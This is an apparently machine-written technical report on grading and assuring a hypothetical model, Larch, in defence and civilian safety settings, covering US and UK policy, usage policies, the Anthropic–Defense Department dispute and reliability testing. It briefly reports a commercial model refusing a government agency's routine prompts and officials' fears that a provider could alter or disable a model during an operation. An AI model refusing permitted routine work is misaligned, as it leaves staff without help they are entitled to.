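US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It classifies uses of AI, not models. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency's duties then include testing the system before deployment, assessing its impact, monitoring it and providing human oversight. The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up federal use of AI, so the heavier requirements apply only to uses that could do serious harm.

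The words "principal basis" add something like authority to the test. A veterans' hospital whose nurses followed Larch's ranking of alarms would have a high-impact use, while an office that used Larch to draft invitations would not. The memorandum has only two grades, so it does not distinguish a model that nobody can stop from one behind several protections. It also excludes national security systems, which include weapons and military command systems, though a defence office's routine administrative software can still be covered.

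The US Department of Defense uses a similar approach for cybersecurity. Its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) bases a system's security category on its mission function, the impact on the mission and the information it handles. Every AI system needs its own assessment and authorisation. The guide recommends that owners review a system's outputs at least at each new authorisation to see whether the category should change. This category does not replace the software criticality index, because it concerns security rather than mishaps.

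The department's buying rules give less guidance on what a programme should demand from a model's provider. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main process for buying software. They traced two fictional programmes, one with AI and one without, through the documents and decisions it requires, and recorded whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support at each point.

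The guidance was consistent on general cybersecurity and on delivering software in modules. It was weak or absent on managing training data, tracing a model's origins, falling performance, and when to retrain. Other documents, including a second White House memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, fill some of these gaps. But Lugo and Davis conclude that programme offices have to rely on inconsistent local interpretation, and they recommend a special route for AI within the existing process. Until that route exists, the crane programme would be wise to write its own contract terms on which model version it is buying and how much notice it gets before a change.

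### The UK Ministry of Defence's risk ratings

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, also requires an ethical risk rating for each use of AI within its scope. Ethical risks here include physical harm. The rating combines a risk's impact with its likelihood and determines who must approve the use.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
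| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a senior official, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

The ministry refuses to publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It argues that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and that a choice at any stage of development could determine whether it complies. The policy's scope likewise depends on how a tool is used. It excludes common office tools if the material they produce poses little risk, but includes a language model in a human resources application. The letter tool would probably be exempt unless someone used it to sort job applications.

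For systems that give advice, the ministry tells teams to identify the operator's other sources of information, because these show how much influence the AI has. This would help in the aircraft technicians' case. If the workshop put its paper manuals in storage after Larch arrived, Larch would gain influence even though nobody had changed the software.

The rating uses residual risk, the risk that remains if all controls are in place and working. At the fuel depot, a spill could kill workers, but the interlocks make it unlikely, so the team might rate the risk as moderate and have it approved locally. If the team has overestimated the interlocks, the rating will be too low and the decision will go to someone too junior. MIL-STD-882E partly avoids this problem because severity doesn't account for protections and the index leaves out likelihood. A cautious assessor could also work out who would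 have to approve the risk if the interlocks failed, and tell that person about the decision.

The ministry refers its teams to Defence Standards 00-055, on software, and 00-056, on whole systems, rather than to the rating, to decide how much safety work a project needs. A project therefore needs a safety grade as well as an approval level, and a "minor" rating does not exempt it from tests that the safety standards require.

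The policy places almost all the duties on the ministry and its direct suppliers. It requires the same level of confidence in AI from outside as in AI that the ministry develops. A supplier that builds on someone else's software has to explain convincingly why this does not undermine confidence in the result. If evidence is missing, the ministry's team may have to produce it. Before anyone reuses an existing model, the person who owns the risk must have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Larch's provider might never sign a contract with the ministry, and would then have no duties under the policy. The ministry's remaining option is to do without AI, since the policy forbids adopting it for a job if the uncertainty about the system is too great.

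Part 1 of JSP 936 dates from November 2024, and the UK Ministry of Defence is supposed to review it at least every two years. In a 2025 report, the ministry described it as its principal policy framework for AI. Part 2 contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but it was not available to the public in July 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project with the ministry's research laboratory. Without it, an outside supplier can see who approves a "major" risk but cannot easily check why a project received that rating.

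### When people exceed the declared purpose

All these schemes depend on someone describing the use correctly. Under the EU Act, the first description comes from a company that may save money by keeping it narrow. Suppose the office in the table bought its letter tool from a vendor that described it as being for "drafting correspondence". A manager then pastes in 200 job applications and asks the tool which ten people to interview. The employer has probably changed the tool's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, with legal duties the manager doesn't know about.

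High-risk systems have some protection against this, because their providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The letter tool's vendor has no such duty, since the tool's declared purpose is not high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that repurposing can move a system into a higher risk tier, and that operators must anticipate changes that would bring new duties. An employer can do this only if it knows what its staff use the tool for.

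The declared purpose is a sensible starting point for grading a system, as long as somebody checks it against real use. If the EU instead graded each system by the worst use anyone might find for it, every chat assistant would be high-risk, because someone could use it to choose employees, and the grade would be no more useful than an index of 1 for every model. JSP 936 requires such checks for in-scope systems. Teams must monitor the operational environment to make sure that the AI stays within the conditions for which they approved it. For a general-purpose model, those conditions should include the kinds of question that people may ask.

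## Writing and checking the assumptions of use

JSP 936 requires teams to keep a system within its approved conditions, which is possible only if those conditions are specific enough to check. The supplier of a conventional component states such conditions in its safety manual as assumptions of use, but the provider of a general-purpose model usually supplies a usage policy, a contract and a system card instead. The integrator has to use these documents and its own tests to work out the conditions under which the safety evidence holds.

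### The parts of a usable assumption

Suppose the fuel depot's engineers tested Larch on 2,000 transfer orders, all typed in English. Their results apply in service only if the depot keeps sending Larch similar orders. A usable assumption would record this condition in five parts.

| Part | Entry for the fuel depot |
|---|---|
| Condition | Every order is typed, in English and no longer than 500 words |
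| Evidence that depends on it | The tests of whether Larch reads orders correctly |
| Integrator's check | Engineers submit a scanned order, an order in French and an order of 501 words, and confirm that the order form rejects all three |
| Monitor | The shift supervisor, who receives a weekly count of rejected orders |
| If it fails | Larch requests no valve movement, and a clerk enters the order by hand |

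Two people looking at the same order should agree on whether it meets the condition. "Orders must be clear" would not work, because the clerk who wrote a confusing order probably thought it was clear.

The second entry saves work later. If the depot starts taking orders in French, its engineers have to repeat the reading tests, but they can keep the results of the interlock tests, which don't depend on language.

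The response to a failure has to leave the system safe. Providers often reserve the right to suspend customers who break a usage policy, but a suspension during a fuel transfer could leave the inlet valve open. A monitor that halted Larch could do the same.

### What providers supply now

A usage policy sets contractual rules for what customers may do. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to review certain advice in fields such as law, healthcare and insurance before it goes out. The customer remains responsible for accuracy. The requirement covers only output that reaches consumers, and the listed fields don't include aircraft maintenance, so the technicians' workshop could comply without reviewing anything.

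OpenAI's October 2025 policy is broader and forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review, including in critical infrastructure, medicine and the safety components of products. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model whose weights anyone may download under a licence, bans some uses outright, including the operation of heavy machinery. Under the licence, Meta also supplies the model "as is", without promising that it will work for any particular purpose.

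System cards contain more technical information. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported errors of a factor of ten or more in quantities, and the card for GPT-6 Astra warned that a monitor may stop legitimate work. An engineer can turn both warnings into assumptions. In the workshop, ordinary software could reject any torque outside the permitted range for that type of bolt. At the depot, the controller could close the inlet valve whenever Larch stops responding. But neither card gives an error rate for torque settings or valve requests, so the engineer still has to measure those rates.

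The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, sets minimum practices for providers of specialised models in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. These include disclosing intended uses, limitations, test methods and gaps in the testing. The guidance also recommends giving integrators their own guide to safe development, but does not include this in the minimum.

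The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give integrators enough information for a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the usage policy, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

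The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds a standard form for this information. It also commits signatories to answer integrators' requests for more information, normally within 14 days. A defence integrator may have no right to any of this for a purely military system. It should still ask, because a provider with civilian customers in Europe will already have written the document.

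An engineer reading these documents can sort their clauses into permissions, technical conditions and disclaimers.

| Clause | Kind | Use to a safety engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 policy: no operation of heavy machinery | Permission (refused) | The crane team needs Meta's consent or another model |
| OpenAI policy: no automated high-stakes decisions without human review | Permission, with a condition attached | Some review is necessary, but the engineer must decide how good it has to be |
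| Annex XII: maximum size of inputs and outputs | Technical condition | Engineers can enforce the limit in software and test it |
| Anthropic policy: the customer is responsible for accuracy | Disclaimer | The integrator has to find its own evidence |
| Llama licence: "as is" | Disclaimer | The same |

Technical conditions are the rarest of the three. Even Annex XII, the most useful of these sources, does not require error rates for particular tasks or a list of the conditions under which test results no longer apply.

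### Allowed uses and supported uses

An integrator needs both a usage policy, which sets out what the provider allows, and a safety manual, which sets out the conditions under which the evidence is valid.

Larch's policy may allow technicians to ask about torque settings even though the provider has never tested Larch on a maintenance manual. The workshop would comply with its contract but have no evidence that the answers are right. Its engineers would have to produce that evidence or stop technicians from asking these questions.

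A use can also break the provider's policy even when good evidence supports it. Suppose a warehouse runs its own tests for a voice-controlled parts lift and meets every requirement for an index of 3. If the provider's policy bans the control of machinery, the warehouse is still not allowed to use Larch for the lift. Further tests would not help, because the warehouse needs the provider's consent.

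Different people often check whether the policy permits a use and whether evidence supports it. A contracts officer may read the policy, see that nothing prohibits maintenance advice and report that the model is "approved for maintenance". An engineer who hears this may mistake it for the result of a safety assessment. To prevent this, the approval record should have separate entries for permission and evidence, with a different person signing each.

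### From "qualified human review" to four assumptions

Suppose the policy for Larch requires a qualified person to review any safety-related advice before someone acts on it. In the technicians' workshop, this review is also one of the protections that keep the index at 2 instead of 1, so the workshop has to know what the review consists of and how well it works.

The technician who asked the question also has a licence, so "qualified" could describe that person. "Review" could mean a quick look at the answer on the way to the aircraft. The workshop's engineers could replace the clause with four assumptions.

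| Condition | Evidence that depends on it | Check before service | Monitor | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is an inspector authorised for this aircraft type, and is not the person who asked | The claim that the inspector is an independent protection | Compare the rota with the list of authorisations | Chief inspector, every shift | The job waits for an authorised inspector |
| Each inspector has at least six minutes for each check | The measured rate of caught errors | Time 50 ordinary checks | Shift manager, from the job count | The manager stops issuing new jobs or adds an inspector |
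| The inspector looks up the value in the current manual before seeing Larch's answer | The claim that one mistake cannot mislead both | Shut Larch down and confirm that the manual still opens in the latest edition | Technical librarian, at each new edition | Nobody signs off the bolt |
| Inspectors catch at least 97% of wrong values | The workshop's decision to count the inspector as a protection | Run 100 planted errors | Safety engineer, every six months | The index becomes 1 until the cause is found and corrected |

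An inspector with six hours for checks in a shift can do 60 checks of six minutes each. If Larch speeds up the technicians so much that they finish 90 jobs, the inspector has only four minutes for each check. The inspector is as competent as before, but Larch has made the second assumption false.

The third assumption guards against a shared mistake. If the workshop's network gives both Larch and the inspector an old edition of the manual, their values will match but may both be wrong.

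To measure how many errors inspectors catch, the safety engineer could mix work orders containing wrong values with ordinary ones. The wrong orders would be for a training rig, so no bad bolt would end up on an aircraft. Suppose the engineer plants 100 errors and the inspectors catch them all. If their chance of missing each error were p, they would catch all 100 with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.03, so the workshop can be 95% confident that inspectors miss no more than about 3% of errors like these. That just meets the condition, so a single miss would mean running more trials.

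The words "like these" matter because any inspector would notice a torque ten times too high, but might accept the value for the bolt on the next line of the table. The planted errors should therefore copy mistakes that Larch has made. The engineer should also avoid announcing the trial, because people check more carefully when they know they are being tested.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

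In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense went to court after disagreeing over two clauses in a usage policy. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The policy for this work permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see the department's prompts.

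In autumn 2025, the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. It argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He accepted that the department makes military decisions,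 and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also gave a non-technical reason, saying that removing the limits would contradict its values and founding purpose.

The department held that the law should limit what the armed forces do, and that a supplier's terms should not add further limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation. He also wrote that the company had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a model that a mission depends on.

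Michael later explained that the approval role referred to a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy. If Michael's account is right, his objection makes sense from an engineering standpoint, because a condition that depends on a phone call during an operation can fail when the line is busy. The parties should agree on exceptions before the system enters service.

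The talks failed. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The courts have reached different results on the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set one aside. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that the law it used concerns sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department deployed it. Lin also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

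On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national security functions, as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

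Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's legal analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority relied instead on the company's role in training the model, the updates it could in theory supply, and earlier refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk for which the law allows exclusion, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report republished by Formosa Deportiva.

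The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought that it would probably agree.

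Meanwhile, the second designation stands, so the department can keep Claude out of its contractors' defence work. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported that 90% of the department's classified AI workload had left Anthropic by September. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. These limits are wider than the two that the California court described as the remaining disagreement.

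The ruling will not change how reliably Claude performs in a weapon, whoever wins. The clause on autonomous warfare combined a prohibition with a technical warning, so negotiating over the prohibition put the warning at risk. If Anthropic had also stated the warning in a safety manual, with the tests behind it, the department could have rejected the prohibition and kept the warning. It could also have repeated the tests, the best way to address any suspicion that the company was presenting its values as engineering. The surveillance clause, by contrast, rests mainly on a view about what the law should allow, which no test of the model could settle.

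The appeals court's reading may also affect how providers restrict their models. If training a restriction into a model can count as manipulating it, a provider that sells to the department has a reason to put the restriction in writing and let the integrator's software enforce it. This might help safety work, since engineers can inspect and test ordinary software more easily than a model's trained behavior.

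### Conditions that nobody can see or nobody owns

Secrecy can prevent a provider from learning that its assumptions are false. A monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before they approve it, and Anthropic only responds to their feedback and requests. A defence ministry has good reasons to work this way, so the person monitoring each assumption must belong to the ministry or one of its contractors. The ministry can still report a failure without revealing the operation, for example by telling the provider that the model confused pounds with newtons.

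Integrators have a similar problem with training data. The Partnership on AI asks providers to describe their approach to training data, and Annex XII covers its type and origin, but the workshop could not tell from either whether Larch was trained on a withdrawn edition of the manual. The workshop should not write an assumption that it cannot check, but it could require its own software to give Larch the right page of the current manual with each question and to reject any value that does not appear on that page.

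A provider can change a model's permitted uses without changing the model. In January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy and removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses. The change came with no new evidence about whether the models were fit for military work. A provider could also add a ban, which would prohibit an integrator from running a system that still works as well as before. The integrator should keep a dated copy of the policy it relied on and negotiate a notice period long enough to replace the model.

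Conditions can also get lost between organisations. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to enable suitable use, and the court saw no sign that the agency considered the limits malicious or negligent. If the agency's approval record had listed the assumption that this version would answer its staff's routine questions, someone would have been responsible for testing those questions first.

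In another example from the court papers, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while speaking to a software vendor that supported the department. Anthropic later confirmed that it had no objection. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the use or something else, and an engineer would have treated each kind of doubt very differently. A doubt about ability should go to whoever monitors the relevant assumption, who can order a test or stop the function.

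If no such person exists, the integrator should treat the assumption as false when setting the grade. In the workshop, if nobody measured the inspector's catch rate, the inspector would not count as a protection, and the technicians' assistant would have an index of 1.

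## Testing whether evidence about the model supports the grade

If the technicians' workshop can show that its inspectors catch enough errors, its assistant keeps an index of 2. The index determines how much evidence the workshop needs about Larch itself. An appendix to the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' 2018 guide lists the requirements, design, coding and testing tasks for each index. About 25 tasks apply at index 4 and more than 50 at index 1, in addition to the planning and hazard analysis that every programme must do.

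### Which tasks make sense for a closed model

The authorities wrote the list of tasks for conventional software, whose code the developer can read. An integrator that buys access to a closed model can still write safety requirements, trace each one to a hazard, and test how the whole system responds to bad inputs. Other tasks need the provider, because only it has the program that runs the model and the record of the model's past faults. A few tasks have no clear meaning for learned weights.

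| Task | Indices that require it | Who could do it for Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Trace safety requirements to hazards | 1 to 4 | The integrator |
| Test invalid inputs, failure conditions and abnormal start-up | 1 and 2 | The integrator |
| Check simulations against real equipment | 1 and 2 | The integrator |
| Review fault reports for effects on safety | Every programme | The integrator, if the provider shares its reports |
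| Inspect the code for faults | 1 | The provider, for the program that runs the weights |
| Trace code to safety requirements | 1 to 3 | Nobody, for the weights |
| Show that every variable and statement has a predefined behaviour | 1 | Nobody, for the weights |
| Show that the tests exercise the structure of the code | 1 to 3, more strictly at 1 and 2 | Nobody, for the weights |

The program that runs the weights is ordinary software that queues requests, performs the arithmetic and returns the text. Its code would be worth inspecting, because a fault in it could send the depot an answer meant for another customer. Reading through the weights would not be useful, because they are only numbers and nobody can identify the ones that make Larch pick the right tank.

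Tests of code structure have a similar problem. Suppose a conventional controller contains the rule "keep the valve shut if the tank is full or a crew is working on the pipe". At index 1, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. One test has a full tank and no crew, another has a crew and an empty tank, and a third has neither. Larch contains no such rule for a tester to find. In many language models, the same arithmetic runs for every request, so a single prompt could run nearly every line of code and show almost nothing about whether Larch reads orders correctly.

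The integrator cannot simply delete the tasks that make no sense. The authorities let a programme change which indices a task applies to if the developer and the acquirer (the government office that buys the system) both approve the reasons. They treat rewording a task as a last resort. MIL-STD-882E also advises that a tailored scheme meet or exceed the original level of rigour. Testing every kind of order the depot receives would be a sensible substitute for code coverage, but the depot should openly propose it as one.

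When a safety-significant function changes, a programme at index 3 or stricter must repeat all the tests of that function. This is harder than it looks if nothing separates the function from the rest of the software, because the rest then needs tests of the same rigour. In the technicians' assistant, nothing separates questions about rotor bolts from questions about reading lights, so a change that affects one calls for tests of both.

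In a May 2024 briefing, Mutuel, of the US Army's aviation and missile safety office, said current safety requirements were probably not adapted to AI. Her office had begun to revise its software safety regulation, including how it sets the level of rigour and assesses defects.

### The risk that undone tasks leave behind

Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme that leaves out a required task must record a risk, graded from index 1 (high) to index 4 (low), and either pay for the missing work or ask an official to accept the risk. The official must decide before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. For a serious or high risk, a user representative of equivalent rank must formally agree first.

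The rule gives no credit for partial work. The fuel depot, at index 2, would record a serious risk whether it skipped only the design analysis or did none of the tasks. The official therefore needs a list of the undone tasks as well as the risk level. The list should distinguish tasks the depot skipped to save money from tasks nobody knows how to do.

If the programme completes the tasks, it uses the results to reassess the risk of the hazard, as Smith's 2012 conference briefing on the standard explains. If the tests have found software defects, the standard's non-binding guidance rates each one partly by how many independent protections remain between it and a catastrophic or critical mishap.

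| Independent interlocks or human actions that remain | Risk level of the defect |
|---|---|
| None | High |
| One | Serious |
| Two | Medium |
| Three | Low |

Suppose the depot finds that Larch sometimes requests more fuel than a tank can hold. The controller checks the free space before it approves a request, and a separate float switch closes the inlet if the tank is nearly full. Two protections remain, so the defect is a medium risk. If engineers then discover that the controller and the switch share a power supply, the protections are not independent and the risk is serious rather than medium.

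Neither rating depends on how often Larch misreads an order. To find that out, the depot has to test Larch on orders like its own.

### Why a benchmark score does not transfer

Providers publish benchmark scores, which a programme may offer as evidence. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a benchmark score and a reliability claim are about different things. A benchmark score summarises results on tasks that the benchmark's makers selected, often for their difficulty. A reliability claim is about the probability that a service will meet its users' requirements, without failure, in future use under stated conditions.

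The paper is a research agenda, not a validated method. Zhao says the framework still needs testing as a whole, and the numbers in the main example are invented. The statistics behind the framework are much older and well established, but it is less certain whether anyone can measure a language model's use and failures well enough to apply them.

Zhao distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. In debug testing, people look for faults to fix, so they choose hard or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in service, so they choose cases closer to ordinary use and ask whether the remaining risk is low enough.

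Testing can find many faults and still miss the ones that cause most failures. Zhao cites a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period.

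A user's mix of tasks can also change the result. In an evaluation that Zhao describes, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers about 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%.

Changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning can also affect a model's accuracy. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao also cites, found that such changes made the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B vary by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old and small, and newer ones may vary less. To find out how much Larch varies, the depot has to test it with its own order form.

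A single score may also hide the kind of error that matters most. Zhou and colleagues found that models adapted to follow instructions were right more often, but they also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which people overlooked. If the model at the depot refuses, the order goes to a clerk, but a plausible wrong tank number goes to the controller.

### The same model under two operational profiles

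An operational profile lists the kinds of request a system receives in real use and how often each occurs. For each possible request x, let P(x) be its share of use. Let O(x) be 1 if the system's response is a dangerous failure, and 0 otherwise. Zhao's formula adds up the products over all requests:

failure probability = Σ P(x) × O(x)

This version suits conventional software that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, and nobody can list every request. Engineers can instead group similar requests and replace the 0 or 1 with each group's failure probability.

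Suppose two fuel depots use the same version of Larch. Depot A supplies one air base, whose staff nearly always use the standard form. Depot B also supplies visiting forces, who order in gallons or pounds and sometimes send their own forms.

| Kind of order | Chance that Larch fails | Share at depot A | Adds to A's total | Share at depot B | Adds to B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.0001 | 98% | 0.000098 | 70% | 0.00007 |
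| Needs a unit conversion | 0.01 | 2% | 0.0002 | 25% | 0.0025 |
| Rare format | 0.1 | 0% | 0 | 5% | 0.005 |
| All orders | | 100% | about 0.0003 | 100% | about 0.0076 |

Larch fails about 25 times as often at depot B as at depot A, although the weights are identical. The expected number of failures in 10,000 orders is three at depot A and about 76 at depot B. Only one order in twenty at depot B has a rare format, but these orders cause two-thirds of the failures there.

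The most doubtful number in the table is the 0% for rare formats at depot A. If 1% of its orders had a rare format instead of a routine one, its failure probability would more than quadruple, to about 0.0013. An engineer who found no rare formats in 300 past orders could not rule this out, because a random sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time even if the true share were 1%.

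The depots also have to define what counts as one request and one failure. Zhao's framework is for services that answer people, and he says it needs further work for AI agents, which take a series of actions. Larch may request several valve movements for one order, so the sensible unit is the whole transfer. A transfer that puts the fuel in the right tank still counts as a failure if Larch opened a wrong valve on the way.

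A failure in this sense may not cause a spill, because the interlocks may prevent it. Zhao also warns that a low average failure probability does not by itself show that a system is safe. Testing on the depot's own orders partly addresses the Department of Defense's objection to historical data, because the test data come from the application itself. But even with good results, the index stays at 2, so the depot still has to do the analysis that index 2 requires.

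### How many tests a claim needs

Depot A wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that Larch fails on fewer than one order in 1,000. If the failure probability were exactly 0.001, Larch would pass n independent tests in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 2,994.2, so the depot needs 2,995 tests without a failure. The workshop's trial of its inspectors used the same calculation. Allowing one failure would raise the number of tests to about 4,740.

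A good model can easily fail such a trial. Larch's failure probability at depot A is about 0.0003, which is three times better than the claim, but it has only a 41% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. The depot should therefore decide in advance how many failures it will allow and plan for the longer trial. If it restarted the trial after each failure, the model would eventually pass by luck.

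Stronger claims quickly become impractical to test. To show that Larch fails on fewer than one order in a million, the depot would need about three million tests without a failure. MIL-STD-882E generally reserves "improbable" for mishaps with a probability below one in a million, so a programme that wants to call a fatal accident improbable cannot justify doing so by testing the model alone.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and tests of a language model often are not. If the depot submits the same order ten times, it will probably get much the same answer each time and learn little more than it would from one test. Ten rewordings of an order are more informative because a model may fail on one wording and not another. But the rewordings still share a tank number, a fuel type and anything else that might cause Larch to make an error.

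Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the depot writes 300 orders and rewords each one to make ten versions, for 3,000 tests in all. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 3,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 545 independent tests. With no failures, they support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.0055, rather than the 0.001 that 3,000 independent tests would support. If ρ is 1, they count as only 300 tests, and the depot can claim only about 0.01.

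Someone also has to decide whether each answer is right. If the checker misses half of Larch's dangerous failures, 2,995 apparent passes support a claim of 0.002. Using a second language model as the checker would save time, but Zhao warns that such judges have biases and that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share. For valve requests, the depot can avoid most of these problems by having a person write down the correct valves for each order before the test.

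Tests that concentrate on hard cases can still contribute to the estimate. If depot B tests Larch on 1,000 orders in rare formats and it fails on 100, its failure probability for that group is about 0.1. Rare formats make up 5% of the depot's orders, so they add about 0.005 to the overall failure probability. Testing a rare group directly is more efficient than waiting for examples to turn up in a random sample. However, weighting cannot make up for a kind of order that the tests left out, so depot A's results would be poor evidence for depot B.

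All the tests must use one version of the model with its final prompt and settings, because results from one version may not hold for the next.

### IEC 61508's position and a proposal from the US Navy

IEC 61508 recommends techniques for each of its four safety integrity levels. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) reports that the standard's part on software does not recommend AI at level 2 or above, because AI can make it harder to show that software is correct, understandable, predictable and testable. An integrator faces the same difficulties when it tries to apply the structural tasks to Larch's weights.

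Sovrano and Masetti say that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures, but their reading may be too broad. The entry they cite seems to concern only AI that corrects faults while a system is running, and "not recommended" is weaker than a ban. They expected a change by 2024, but Zhao's 2026 paper still cites the 2010 edition. An engineer should read the entry in the edition that the contract specifies before relying on it as a prohibition or dismissing it.

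A civilian fuel depot could follow even the strict reading and still use Larch. The integrity level applies to the safety function, such as stopping the flow before a tank overflows. If conventional devices perform that function, Larch can still read the orders.

Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, proposes that developers supply extra evidence for an AI function through an AI development plan made up of five documents, most of them about the quality of the training data. A CDRL is the list of documents that a US defence contractor must deliver. The Navy's ordnance safety office funded the research, but the recommendations are Nagy's own, not Navy policy.

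An integrator using a closed model can answer some of his questions. The developer must explain why AI suits the function better than conventional software, and why the function needs as much autonomy as it has. The depot can explain both without seeing Larch's weights, but it would have to ask the provider about other matters, such as where the training data came from and whether an outside body has reviewed it.

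Nagy also offers a way to measure how well training data matches a system's real work. Engineers rank the attributes of the input by their importance in operation. They then rank the same attributes by how often they appear in the training data, and calculate a score out of 10 for how well the two rankings agree. His example, with 17 attributes, scores 8.3.

The depot cannot do this with Larch's training data, but it could use the method on its own test orders. If engineers rank the tank number first and the fuel type second, but few test orders vary the fuel type, the tests don't cover fuel type well enough. However, adding test orders to stress the important attributes conflicts with Zhao's approach. Such orders are good for finding faults, but the test set no longer reflects how often each kind of order arrives. The depot would have to weight the results before using them to estimate a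 failure probability.

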